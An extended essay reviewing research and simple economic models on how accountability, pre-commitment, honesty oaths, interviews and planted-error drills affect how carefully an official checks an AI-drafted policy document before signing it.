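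Having to explain a method can also take effort away from the task. In one of Sluga's experiments, participants had to correct twelve false equations in matchstick Roman numerals, such as VI = VII + I, by moving one matchstick in each. One group's bonus depended only on how clearly they described their strategy. This group gave up early on more problems than the other groups did and put more effort into the description. The harm may have been slight, because Sluga's experiments didn't show a reliable difference between process and outcome accountability in how many of these problems people solved. Still, an official whose manager reads only her note on how she checked the draft has a similar reason to put effort into the note instead of the checking.

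### Attempts to repeat the findings

In 1992 Simonson and Staw reported that people put less additional money into a failing investment when they had to answer for how they decided than when they had to answer for the result. They called process accountability a potentially powerful way to stop people from putting more money into failing investments. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment, keeping the materials and procedure as close to the original as possible, and found no effect. They found none in a second experiment either, with more participants and stronger accountability instructions.

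The failure may have more to do with the tendency that accountability was supposed to correct than with accountability itself. The classic evidence that people invest more in failing projects they feel responsible for comes from a 1976 experiment by Staw, which has not held up well either. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no sign of the tendency among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw's result. If these experiments don't reliably produce the tendency, there may be little for any form of accountability to reduce.

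The phone experiment has replicated somewhat better. Sluga repeated it with the same instructions at the university where de Langhe and colleagues had run it, and one of the original researchers reviewed his materials. People again predicted more accurately when they had to justify their method, but the difference was about half the original size and too uncertain to rule out no effect. It was especially small in a new version where two of the four features were irrelevant to popularity. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues included the phone task in their second experiment and found no significant effect.

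Sluga also asked participants how confident they were in their predictions. Process accountability did not make their confidence better calibrated, though Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had found that it did. This wasn't a direct test, because Sluga's participants were accountable for their predictions and not for their confidence. In another experiment, participants had to combine past data with feedback as they went along, and those accountable for results were slightly more accurate. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen reported a null result for process accountability in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017).

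Sluga concluded that the differences in his experiments were small, variable and as likely to favour one form as the other. He considered three reasons why earlier research looks more favourable to process accountability. The effects may depend on the task, his experiments may have been too weak, or journals may have published the successes and left out the failures. He found the last credible enough to justify more work. He suggested a meta-analysis that includes unpublished results and, for researchers who still believe in the distinction, a large experiment run by several laboratories. Neither seems to have appeared by late 2026.

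The broadest survey of accountability experiments doesn't settle the matter. Aleksovska, Grimmelikhuijsen and Schillemans note in *Lessons for Public Administration from Five Decades of Experimental and Behavioral Research* that governments have invested heavily in accountability systems, with mixed reported effects. Aleksovska's supplement to the review (2019) lists 211 studies with 266 experiments. Some are field experiments on how employees rate their colleagues and how police intervene in riots, but participants tend to be students in laboratories. The search covered publications only up to 2016, so it leaves out the forecasting tournament and the failed replications.

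The evidence doesn't show that questioning officials about their reasoning reliably produces better judgement than rewarding them for results. A department therefore has to choose between the two mostly on other grounds, the most important probably being how soon it can find out whether the official was right.

### What someone can ask the official this week

Outcome accountability did well in the tournament under conditions the official doesn't have. The questions had definite answers, and forecasters received an accuracy score about three times a month for ten months, or roughly thirty scores in all. Suppose the official signs twenty policies a year, and two of them eventually produce a clear result that can be traced to something she should have noticed. She would need fifteen years to get as much feedback.

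Results can also mislead. If the department can't recruit enough inspectors, the scheme may cost only £4 million after all, and nobody will discover that the estimate was wrong. If building costs rise sharply, the official could be blamed for an overspend on a policy she checked carefully. She may be working in another department by then, and if serious mistakes are rare, she may never hear about one.

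The department can examine her reasoning, by contrast, almost immediately. On Thursday she can still remember which sources she opened, why she accepted the figure on page 31 and what she decided not to check. The department can also still correct the policy, rather than finding the mistake in two years' time.

Some results are also available the same week. The scheme's eventual cost is not yet known, but anyone with both the draft and the finance note can check in a few minutes whether they match. A reviewer could compare several statements from the signed policy with their sources, then ask the official how she had checked them. She would answer for the document's accuracy as well as her method, much like the hybrid group in the tournament. She would also find it harder to satisfy the reviewer with a good explanation of a wrong figure.

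This matters more when an AI system wrote the draft. Participants in the experiments described here had to produce their own explanations, but the official can ask the system why £4 million is a reasonable estimate and get a persuasive page within seconds, without having checked anything. That page will help her less if the reviewer asks what the finance note said and why she preferred the draft's figure.

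## Commitments made before reading the draft

When a reviewer asks the official on Thursday why she accepted the £4 million estimate, she may give an honest answer she worked out on Wednesday. The reviewer would learn more from a note the official wrote before opening the file.

Writing such a note is a form of pre-commitment, binding oneself before seeing the material to be judged. The official could write down the criteria the policy has to meet, her own answer to a question it deals with, or a promise to be honest and careful. Asking for any of these may seem odd, because people who have taken a position and expect to answer for it tend to look for ways to justify it, which is called defensive bolstering. Whether an early commitment helps seems to depend on what she commits to.

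### Fixing the criteria

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked people to assess a male or female applicant for police chief who was either streetwise or formally educated. Participants favoured men by changing their view of what the job required, rather than by claiming that men were better qualified. They treated education as more important when a man had it than when a woman did, so they could prefer a man and still believe they had judged on merit.

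In a later experiment, some participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the shifting criteria helped cause the discrimination and weren't just an excuse people gave afterwards.

A draft could shift the criteria a reader judges it by. Suppose an AI system had 300 consultation responses to work from and half a page on costs. It might produce eight good pages on the consultation and one thin page on costs. An official who hasn't decided what she needs to know may find the draft impressively thorough, because she has judged it by what it does well. If she had written down before reading it that the costing mattered most, she would be more likely to notice how thin that page is.

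This is only an analogy, since Uhlmann and Cohen measured fairness between applicants and their participants had no errors to find. Criteria chosen in advance can also be bad. An official who commits to a checklist that omits the finance note will miss the £14 million more consistently than one with no checklist.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A person can also commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before they can accept a machine's advice. Depending on the design, participants in a food-choice task had to choose for themselves first, ask for the AI's advice, or wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance (accepting wrong advice) more than attaching explanations did. But there was a trade-off between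 how well people performed with a design and how much they liked it. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others, which is a problem for an employer because they may be the ones most likely to have checked the draft anyway.

The 2021 results combined the different designs, so it is hard to tell how well each one worked. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them in separate experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI model that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer alongside half of the pairs and could ask for it on the rest. They asked on 27% of those, apparently when they were unsure, and then followed the advice more often than when it was shown automatically. Their overall accuracy was about the same in both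 conditions.

In another experiment, 86 people each judged 40 pairs without help, 40 with the AI's verdict on the screen from the start, and 40 in which they answered first. In the last set, they saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their answer. People did better with either form of advice than with none. The table converts the percentages that Kokje and colleagues report into numbers of wrong final answers.

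| AI's verdict | Pairs judged in each arrangement | Wrong answers, AI's verdict visible from the start | Wrong answers, own verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,182 | 192 | 138 |
| Wrong | 258 | 73 | 97 |
| All | 3,440 | 265 | 235 |

The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically reliable. Deciding first helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, the reverse of what a safeguard against bad advice should do. In 66 of the 97 cases in the lower right of the table, people had made the same mistake as the AI on their own, so they saw no disagreement that might have alerted them to it. In the other 31, they had been right but changed their answer after seeing the AI's.

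The results look better for deciding first when people did see a contradiction. They kept a correct answer 84% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed, which is the benefit Kokje and colleagues emphasise, but they also kept a wrong answer 41% of the time when the AI correctly disagreed. Those who accepted a correction felt no surer of their new answer than people who ended up with a mistake. The participants weren't professionals, and each saw only three wrong AI verdicts in each arrangement, so the figures for bad advice are rough.

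People may enjoy deciding first more than they benefit from it. In *Changing the means of managerial work*, Langer, König and Busch (2020) asked 122 people, mostly students, to hire sales managers. In each of five rounds, participants could listen to six applicants introduce themselves for about a minute and then chose one. Some received an automated ranking of the applicants before listening, some received it after making a provisional choice, and the rest received none.

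The people who saw the ranking after choosing were more satisfied with their decisions, and their confidence in their ability to select staff grew more than the other groups' did. Langer and colleagues found no reliable difference in the quality of the choices, the time people took or how responsible they felt. Quality had little room to vary, because the rankings were always accurate and almost everyone was choosing a top applicant by the fourth round.

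The ranking supported people's first choice 84% of the time, and Langer and colleagues think people took this as a sign they were doing well. An official whose own estimate matched the draft's would probably find that reassuring too. But for about a quarter of the AI's mistakes, the people matching faces had already made the same mistake themselves, so a match is weaker evidence than it feels, particularly if the official and the AI relied on the same outdated file.

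### When the output is a long document

Whether two photographs show the same man is a yes-or-no question, but a 60-page policy has no single answer for the official to write down before reading the draft. She can hardly draft her own version at one o'clock for comparison, either. Welzel and Vincent (2026) point out in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* that research on overreliance has mostly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers.

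A long text also makes it harder to tell whether someone has relied too much on the machine. The official could reject the draft's recommendation and still repeat its wrong figure in her own memo. Welzel and Vincent had 47 people write about a short story by O. Henry, with or without AI suggestions. Those who saw a complete AI answer wrote text closer to it in wording and sentiment. The suggestions contained no errors, so the experiment shows that they influenced people but not that they did harm. That influence is still a reason for the official to write down, before she reads the draft, anything she wants to be her own view.

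*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to the official's. The 214 participants worked on writing assignments, such as one based on a long set of product reviews. An AI system produced a draft and a plan listing the steps it would follow. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and others had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

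Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add to the mental effort of the task. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that combining the exercises may be ineffective or even harmful. Participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, so a department that let its staff choose would probably get the less effective one.

A question about assumptions suits a long document because the reader can ask it without having an answer of her own. The official might ask what the inspection scheme assumes, and notice that it depends on hiring 200 inspectors in a year. In this experiment, though, the researchers chose the questions, and participants answered them once they had the plan. The experiment supports asking a good question before reading a draft, but it didn't test whether people can come up with good questions themselves.

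The wording of the task can also affect which documents people read. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 people to assess factual claims, giving them an AI system's verdict on each and two evidence documents they could open. Participants said the evidence was their most useful source, but used it less when the verdict came with a fluent explanation.

A trial run before the main experiment is even more relevant. Warren and colleagues initially asked people whether each claim was true, and in the first three sessions people often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI system. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so they changed the question to whether to use its prediction or do more research, and added a time limit. Officials filling in an approval form usually answer something like the second question, whether the draft is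 ready. The official would have more reason to open the finance note if she had to state on the form what the scheme will cost. Three sessions are very weak evidence, but rewording a form is easy.

### Promising to be honest

Many forms already ask for a promise, usually in a declaration above the signature. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people fill in forms more honestly when they sign at the top instead of the bottom. Their appealing theory was that signing first reminds people to be honest before they answer, whereas a signature at the bottom comes too late to do so. The evidence included a field experiment at a car insurance company, where customers who signed at the top reported about 10% more miles, even though higher mileage could raise their premiums.

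In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect, even when they closely repeated one of the original laboratory experiments, this time with more than 1,200 people. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had recorded very different mileages before anyone signed the new forms. In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The supposed customers were about as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000, which is not how real mileage is distributed. The journal retracted the paper the following month. So there is no good evidence for moving the signature line to the front page of a policy.

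A promise to be honest can still make people somewhat more honest. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants earned small sums by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so people who declared less kept more. People who saw no oath declared 82.3% of their income on average, and people who saw one declared 86.2%. The table shows the results for some of the oaths.

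| Oath | Average share of income declared | People who under-declared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Promise to be honest when reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| Plain promise, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Plain promise, plus a statement that dishonesty takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% |
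| Plain promise, sworn on one's honour | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| Plain promise, made to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Ten of the 21 oaths reliably beat no oath. None reliably beat the plain promise once the researchers had allowed for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is only suggestive. Oaths that named the exact act or the rule seem to have worked better than those that appealed to honour, character or trust. The predictions of the researchers who helped choose the oaths were almost unrelated to the actual ranking.

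On average, retyping an oath made people barely more honest than ticking a box did. But when the oath named the act of reporting income, retyping it raised the share of income declared by 12.6 percentage points compared with no oath, while ticking a box raised it by 5.0. People were also slightly more honest when they promised just before declaring their income rather than before the sorting task, but Zickfeld and colleagues considered the difference too small to matter.

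Other experiments suggest modest benefits. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41% when participants could sign a truth-telling oath, although the statistical evidence for this overall drop was weak. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small average effect across several studies, but in one of them the oath made people less honest.

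The larger problem with applying these results to signatories is that people in the games knew the truth and were tempted to hide it. The official who signs off £4 million doesn't know the figure is wrong, and she can keep a promise of honesty without opening the finance note. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* separates lying from lack of effort. Online workers had to flip a coin ten times and report the number of heads, and the researchers used response times to identify those who hadn't flipped it. An oath reduced the biggest lies but not this shirking.

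An oath may therefore improve what the official says about her checking more than the checking itself. She can declare that she reviewed the document with due care after almost any amount of checking. But if she has to write that she compared the cost on page 31 with the finance note, she must either do it or knowingly lie. This specific wording resembles the wording that did best in the tax game, though nobody seems to have tested it on people approving documents.

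### Committing to a standard or to a verdict

Suppose the official writes at one o'clock that the cost must agree with the finance department's figure. If she then finds a different figure, £14 million, in the finance note, she looks careful. If she had written that the scheme is affordable, the same discovery would show that she was wrong. She has a reason to avoid looking for problems once she has committed to a verdict, but not when she has committed only to a standard, which leaves the result open. This would explain how committing early could reduce scrutiny in the first case and increase it in the second.

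The experiments support committing to standards in advance fairly well. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants judged more fairly when they had fixed their criteria beforehand, and Ghosh and colleagues reduced overreliance by giving people a question to answer. The evidence that committing to a verdict does harm is more mixed. People matching faces kept 41% of their wrong answers after a correct objection, but they kept correct answers about twice as often and their overall accuracy didn't suffer, so they were doing more than defending their first answers.

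This is probably because nobody was going to question them. Tetlock and colleagues found that stating a position narrowed people's thinking only if they expected to defend it. A private guess may do little damage, and it can help the official see where to look. If she expects the scheme to cost between £10 million and £15 million, a figure of £4 million in the draft will surprise her. Emailing the minister at one o'clock to say that the scheme looks affordable is riskier, because if she changed her mind she would have to take it back in front of him. No experiment has yet compared a standard, a private guess and a public verdict on the same document, so this explanation combines results from quite different tasks.

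Some standards, such as "the policy must increase inspections," settle the main question before the official has read the draft. She can check for this by asking whether a draft that recommended the opposite could also meet the standard.

### Five questions before opening the file

At one o'clock, before opening the draft, the official spends fifteen minutes writing down five questions it must answer, where she will check each answer, and what would make her refuse to sign.

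| Question | Where she will check | She will refuse to sign if |
|---|---|---|
| What will the scheme cost? | The finance department's note | the figures differ by more than 10% and nobody in finance can explain why |
| Which law lets inspectors enter a rented home? | The statute itself | the section cited doesn't give them that power, or the draft leaves out a limit on it |
| How many inspectors will it take? | Current staffing and last year's recruitment | the scheme needs more people than the department can hire |
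| What did landlords and tenants object to most? | Twenty consultation responses chosen at random | an objection that keeps coming up is missing from the draft |
| Where do tenants go if their home fails an inspection? | A housing officer, by phone | the draft has no workable answer |

If she allows 25 minutes for each question, she has an hour and forty minutes left, just enough to read the draft once. She will skip most of the 120 statements she could check, but she will have chosen which ones.

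She starts with the cost and finds that the figure in the draft doesn't match the finance note. Without her list, she might have let that pass. Her rule requires an explanation from someone in finance, so she phones them. If they can't explain the difference, she has to get the figure corrected, miss the five o'clock deadline or cross out a rule she wrote that afternoon. She is free to cross it out, and may have a good reason to, but she can hardly do it without noticing, and a reviewer could ask her about it later.

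The list covers only the problems she thought of. Few people would have thought to ask whether every zoning district in the Kingsland ordinance existed. She still needs to read the whole draft, keeping some attention for problems she didn't expect.

If she also wrote the brief, her questions will probably have the same gaps as the brief, so she should take at least two of them from someone who would like the scheme to fail, such as a lawyer for the landlords. Asking the AI system that wrote the draft would save ten minutes, but it may overlook the same things in the questions as it did in the draft. She also has to keep writing new questions, because by the tenth policy she may be pasting in the same five, and whoever prompts the AI system will have learned to put confident answers to them on the first page.

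## How much scrutiny the prospect of questioning can buy

The official will put this much effort into her next policy only if she has a reason to. Her conscience may be enough, but the department can also hold her accountable for careless signing. A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, gives a rough idea of how much reading this accountability would produce. In the model, she sets conscience aside and weighs only the hours of reading against trouble later.

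### What an hour of reading is worth to her

Suppose a signatory reads a draft for e hours. If it contains a serious error, she finds it with probability 1 − exp(−ke), where k measures how quickly she finds errors. With k = 0.5, she has a 39% chance of finding the error in the first hour, and the same chance in each later hour if she hasn't found it yet.

The chance that the draft contains a serious error is p. If she misses it, someone exposes it with probability a, and the exposure costs her L, measured in hours of her own time. L might cover rewriting the policy, sitting through an inquiry and some damage to her career. On average, the draft then costs her

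e + p a L exp(−ke)

hours. More reading is worthwhile as long as it reduces the second term by more than the time it takes. Her best reading time is therefore

e = (1/k) ln(p a L k),

or zero if that is negative.

Suppose L is 100 hours, one draft in five contains a serious error, and half of missed errors come to light. A signatory who signs drafts unread then loses 10 hours per draft on average, so she reads for 3.2 hours and catches 80% of errors. If only a tenth of missed errors come to light, her average loss from signing unread falls to 2 hours. She then reads nothing, because an hour of reading would save her only 47 minutes on average.

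| Drafts with a serious error | Missed errors that come to light | Hours she reads | Errors she catches | Policies signed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | half | 3.2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10% | half | 1.8 | 60% | 4% |
| 4% | half | 0 | 0% | 4% |
| 20% | a tenth | 0 | 0% | 20% |

As the error rate in the drafts falls from 20% to 4%, the share of policies she signs with an error in them doesn't change, because she responds to better drafts by reading less. Once fewer than 4% of drafts contain an error, she has no reading left to cut, so further improvements in the drafts lead to better policies.

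The department might be content with the same quality for three hours' less work. But the signatory loses only 50 hours on average from a missed error, because half of these errors never come to light. If the department, landlords and tenants together lose 250 hours from each one, 3.2 hours of reading would still be worthwhile when only 4% of drafts contain an error. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that companies deploying AI check too little whenever they are liable for only part of the harm.

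### Paying more as errors get rarer

The department could raise the penalty. To keep her reading for 3.2 hours, it would have to raise L from 100 hours to 500 when 4% of drafts contain an error, and to 2,000 hours, about a year's work, when 1% do.

The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports their finding that an organisation may rationally respond by limiting its use of AI, giving up on human checking, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. They also found that checking costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail.

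Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the amount needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. Random spot checks don't solve this, because most of the items checked would have been right anyway. Under more elaborate rules based on accuracy, the amount needed still grows without limit, but the minimum they proved rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. If the error rate fell from 4% to 0.04%, 1/p would rise a hundredfold and its logarithm only about 2.4 times. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a payment scheme that remains affordable for some time, though it doesn't show that one exists.

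*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also lets the worker choose to do the job herself, in a model that can use the same detection curve. A small difference in how burdensome someone finds the work can then decide whether she does all of it or hands it to the AI and checks nothing. A better AI system can lead people who are poor at checking to hand work over, and the quality of their work may fall as a result. Workers in this model respond sensibly to incentives that differ from their employer's, so these results don't depend on laziness or bias.

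### Questioning her whether or not there is an error

Now suppose that errors never come to light, but a reviewer questions her about the reasoning behind a share q of the policies she signs, chosen at random. If she can't answer, it costs her M hours. Assume that this happens with probability exp(−ke), so that reading prepares her for questions as quickly as it finds errors. Her best reading time becomes

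e = (1/k) ln(q M k),

and p has dropped out. With q = 0.1 and M = 100, she reads for 3.2 hours, whether 20% of drafts contain an error or 1%. When 4% do, the share of policies she signs with an error falls from 4% to 0.8%. If she signs twenty policies a year, she can expect two interviews a year and fails one about every two and a half years.

However, a penalty of 100 hours for a poor interview is harsh. If failing means only an awkward meeting and a second look at the policy, M might be 20 hours. With q = 0.1, she would again read nothing, and the reviewer would have to question her on half of her policies to restore the 3.2 hours.

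Questioning her a tenth as often for ten times the penalty would probably change her behaviour in an office, though it makes no difference in the formula, because her behaviour depends on how answerable she feels. If the reviewer picks one policy in a hundred, she has a 67% chance of signing forty in a row without an interview. If he picks one in ten, the chance is 1.5%. The model also omits the risk that severe penalties may make her defend her mistakes more stubbornly, as in Fox and Staw's role-play.

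The weakest assumption is that she will find errors while reading the draft to prepare for questions. Suppose an AI system writes her a crib sheet from the draft, and she can learn answers from it ten times as fast as by reading the draft. She would spend 47 minutes on it and fail only one interview in fifty. If the crib sheet just repeats the draft, she would find no errors. Questions about the sources, or about which figure she doubted most, would be harder to answer from a crib sheet.

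The model also assumes that an hour of reading uses up exactly an hour of her time. If other work piles up while she reads, so that each hour of reading uses up two, she reads for 1.8 hours and catches 60% of errors.

### Planted errors

The department can also raise p by planting errors in some drafts and recording whether she finds them. Suppose 4% of drafts contain a natural error, half of the missed ones come to light, and the department plants an error in every tenth draft. About 14% of drafts then contain an error, and the department always knows when she has missed a planted one. If she loses 100 hours for missing one, she reads for 3.6 hours and catches 83% of errors, assuming natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

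A crib sheet based on the draft won't help her, because it will repeat the planted errors. She could ask another AI system to compare the draft with the department's files, but if that comparison finds the planted errors, it should also find similar ones that nobody planted, and the department would have little reason to object.

Yin and colleagues propose this arrangement to resolve the paradox. They call the altered items sentinel tasks and pay a bonus for each one a worker corrects. In their simplest example, effort equals the planting rate multiplied by the value of the bonus, so the AI's accuracy no longer affects it. The example assumes that the first few minutes of effort are almost no burden, so even a low planting rate produces some checking. In the model of the official's afternoon, her first hour is as burdensome as her fourth. With no other risk and a penalty of 100 hours, planting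 errors in fewer than 2% of drafts would have no effect on her.

They suggest two ways to create the test errors. The department could alter a correct statement, which is easy but may produce mistakes unlike the AI's own. Or it could reuse a mistake that the AI made and someone corrected, which is harder to recognise as a test but requires a stock of old mistakes. A reviewer who catches the mistaken £4 million estimate this year could save it to plant in a draft next year.

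*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) describes how a workplace could run such a test, which it compares to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. The organisation chooses a significant but not obvious mistake, assesses what could go wrong, runs the drill, checks for harm afterwards, and responds to failures with a warning before anything stronger. In the paper's medical example, an AI system that drafts doctors' replies to patients inserts a small error into perhaps one email in a thousand, and the software stops the doctor from sending that email.

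That rate might suit a doctor who sends dozens of emails a day, but an official who signs twenty policies a year would receive one planted error in fifty years. If one draft in ten had a planted error, she would receive two a year, which is enough to remind her that they exist but too few to measure how well she finds them.

Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious, distrust good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They would never run a drill on a live system in nuclear command, where misleading an operator even once is too dangerous. The stakes are lower for a housing policy, but a planted error that reached the public would be hard to explain, so the department would have to hold each policy after she signed it until someone had removed the error. She might also find the planted error on page 12, assume she has passed, and stop before reaching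 the real one on page 31.

Experimenters have long used deliberate machine errors to measure how well people check, as Skitka did in the flight simulator, but nobody seems to have published a trial of whether the prospect of planted errors makes people check AI drafts more carefully. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data and estimated savings of 70% to 80% of the budget, but they simulated the workers. Hunter and colleagues only outline an experiment, in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 questions and some of them would receive wrong advice on one or two, followed by feedback. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends controlled studies with planted errors but doesn't report one. The case for planted errors therefore rests on theory and on the analogy with scam emails.

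### When agreeing is the cheapest way to pass

Questioning works in the model because the reviewer can tell a good answer from a bad one. If he judges the signatory's answers by whether he agrees with them, she can prepare by finding out what he thinks.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how an employee can end up echoing her boss's opinion even when he wants the truth. Suppose a boss pays an employee to estimate the cost of a scheme, and nobody will ever learn the true cost. He can compare her estimate only with his own rough guess, so he can encourage her to work hard only by rewarding her for coming close to it. If she has some idea of his guess, she will shade her estimate towards it. He may do better to drop the reward and accept less effort in return for an honest answer.

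Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* objects that a boss in this position should hide his opinion until he has the estimate, whereas bosses with yes-men usually make theirs known. The post suggests they do so because a team that agrees looks competent to their own superiors. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) challenges the theory itself, showing that an optimally designed contract can make the employee both work and report honestly. A government department may struggle to write such a contract.

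A reviewer of the inspection policy can avoid much of the problem more simply, by using the finance note instead of his own guess. He has no such document on how landlords will react, so on that question her safest answer may still be the one that matches his guess.

She may also try to look clever. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, studied experts who care only about appearing able, and asked whether their boss should see what they decide or only whether they turn out to be right. His main example can be retold with drafts:

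- Half of all drafts are flawed, and half of all officials are able.
- An able official always recognises a flawed draft, but on a sound one her impression is no better than a coin toss.
- The other officials might as well toss a coin on every draft, and nobody knows which kind of official she is.

An official is therefore more likely to be able if she thinks a draft is flawed (60%) than if she thinks it is sound (33%). If her boss sees her decisions as well as the results, she can't be expected to report her impression honestly, because rejecting a draft always makes her look at least as able as approving it. Officials might reject everything, and they would be right half the time. If the boss learns only whether each decision was right, an official does best to follow her own impression, and she is right 62.5% of the time.

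In this example transparency produces habitual objectors, but with different numbers it could equally produce people who approve everything. Prat also found that the risk falls when the boss is more likely to see the results, because an expert who is bluffing then has more to fear. This is a reason to check some of a signatory's figures against their sources during the interview, rather than ask only about her decision and how she explains it. However, the model concerns a choice between two actions and does not directly address questions about method.

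### Errors that more reading won't find

Penalties and interviews affect e, the time she spends, much more than they affect k, which depends on what she knows, what resources she has available and what kind of error she is looking for.

Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, asked whether the extra effort that accountability produces is enough to overcome auditors' biases. Her framework separates errors that more effort can fix from errors that come from missing knowledge or a faulty way of using it. She examined one bias of each kind. Recency, which is giving too much weight to the latest evidence, is an error that effort can fix. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, found that a simple self-review removed it from staff auditors' judgements of whether a company could stay in business. The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of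 setting aside what one knows when judging what someone else could have known. More effort doesn't fix it, because trying harder doesn't make people forget what they know. It could affect the official's reviewer, who has the finance note in front of him and may think that anyone would have spotted the £14 million.

The official can find the wrong cost if she makes the effort to open the note. But if the draft leaves out a regulation she has never heard of, she could read it for a week without noticing. Suppose 40% of serious errors are of the second kind. In the opening example, where 20% of drafts contain an error and half of missed errors come to light, she would read for 2.2 hours instead of 3.2 and catch 40% of errors instead of 80%. Even if she feared exposure enough to use all four hours, she would catch only 52%.

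Raising k is often a better use of the department's money than raising the penalty. If someone attached the finance note and the statutes to the draft and marked the relevant passages, k might double to 1. She would then read for 2.3 hours and catch 90% of errors, provided every error was one she could recognise. A signatory with k = 0.1 would read nothing, because the same threat wouldn't make such slow checking worthwhile.

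There is little evidence on the value of k for real documents. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the equivalent figure from the records of one clinician, who assessed 38 patients for 14 conditions. They counted a case as correct only if all 14 answers matched those of experts. The clinician got 45% of cases right alone, and the AI got 37%. With the AI's help, the clinician got 39.5% right in about a third less time. Under their model, these results imply that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's mistakes. That is far below 80%, though they offer it as an illustration and not as a test of the theory.

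Better AI may also lower k. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so very accurate output can take more effort to check than poor output. Ibrahim and colleagues add that more capable systems make more convincing mistakes. If k fell from 0.5 to 0.25, an official who expected questions on a tenth of her policies would read for longer (3.7 hours) but catch only 60% of errors.

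*Flow-by-Flow* also points out that even a motivated reviewer has limited time. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half. If the official receives three policies at one o'clock instead of a single policy, she has 80 minutes for each and, with k at 0.5, catches 49% of errors, however much she dreads being questioned.

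Accountability can even make a careful reader's judgement worse. It can lead people to give weight to useless details, as it did when students predicted grades. Lerner and Tetlock's review also describes how people who have to justify a choice between products to an audience whose tastes they don't know become more likely to compromise by picking the middle option, which they can defend on both price and quality.

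People who rated policies for an unknown audience in 1989 mostly didn't move to the middle of the scale, but nobody had offered them a ready-made compromise. The official may have one, because she could split the difference between the draft and the finance note, write £9 million and call it a balanced estimate. She would have read both documents and could give reasons to either side, even though neither document would support her figure.

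## Experiments on people who check machine output

The official who writes £9 million has at least opened both documents. Most research on accountability can't show whether expecting questions would make her do that, because its participants had no machine offering them an answer. A handful of experiments since the 1990s have included one, in simulated flights, combat identification, recruitment and the checking of company reports. Their results conflict on whether accountability helps.

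### Flight simulators and airline pilots

The best-known of these experiments is *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Participants worked on a simulated flight with an automated aid, and the researchers told some of them beforehand what they would have to answer for. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) report in *Check the box!* that participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid's recommendations more and showed less automation bias.

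Both of these demands covered whether the responses were correct, but not every form of accountability does. The aid in Skitka's NASA experiment was usually right, so anyone judged on speed could have done well by following it immediately. If the department judges the official by how many policies she clears before the deadline, she is accountable in a sense, but she can most easily satisfy the department by signing quickly.

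The result is more encouraging than Skitka's, where telling students that they must verify every directive did not measurably reduce errors. People can be told to check without being told that anyone will ask whether they did. This may explain the difference, although the two results come from separate experiments.

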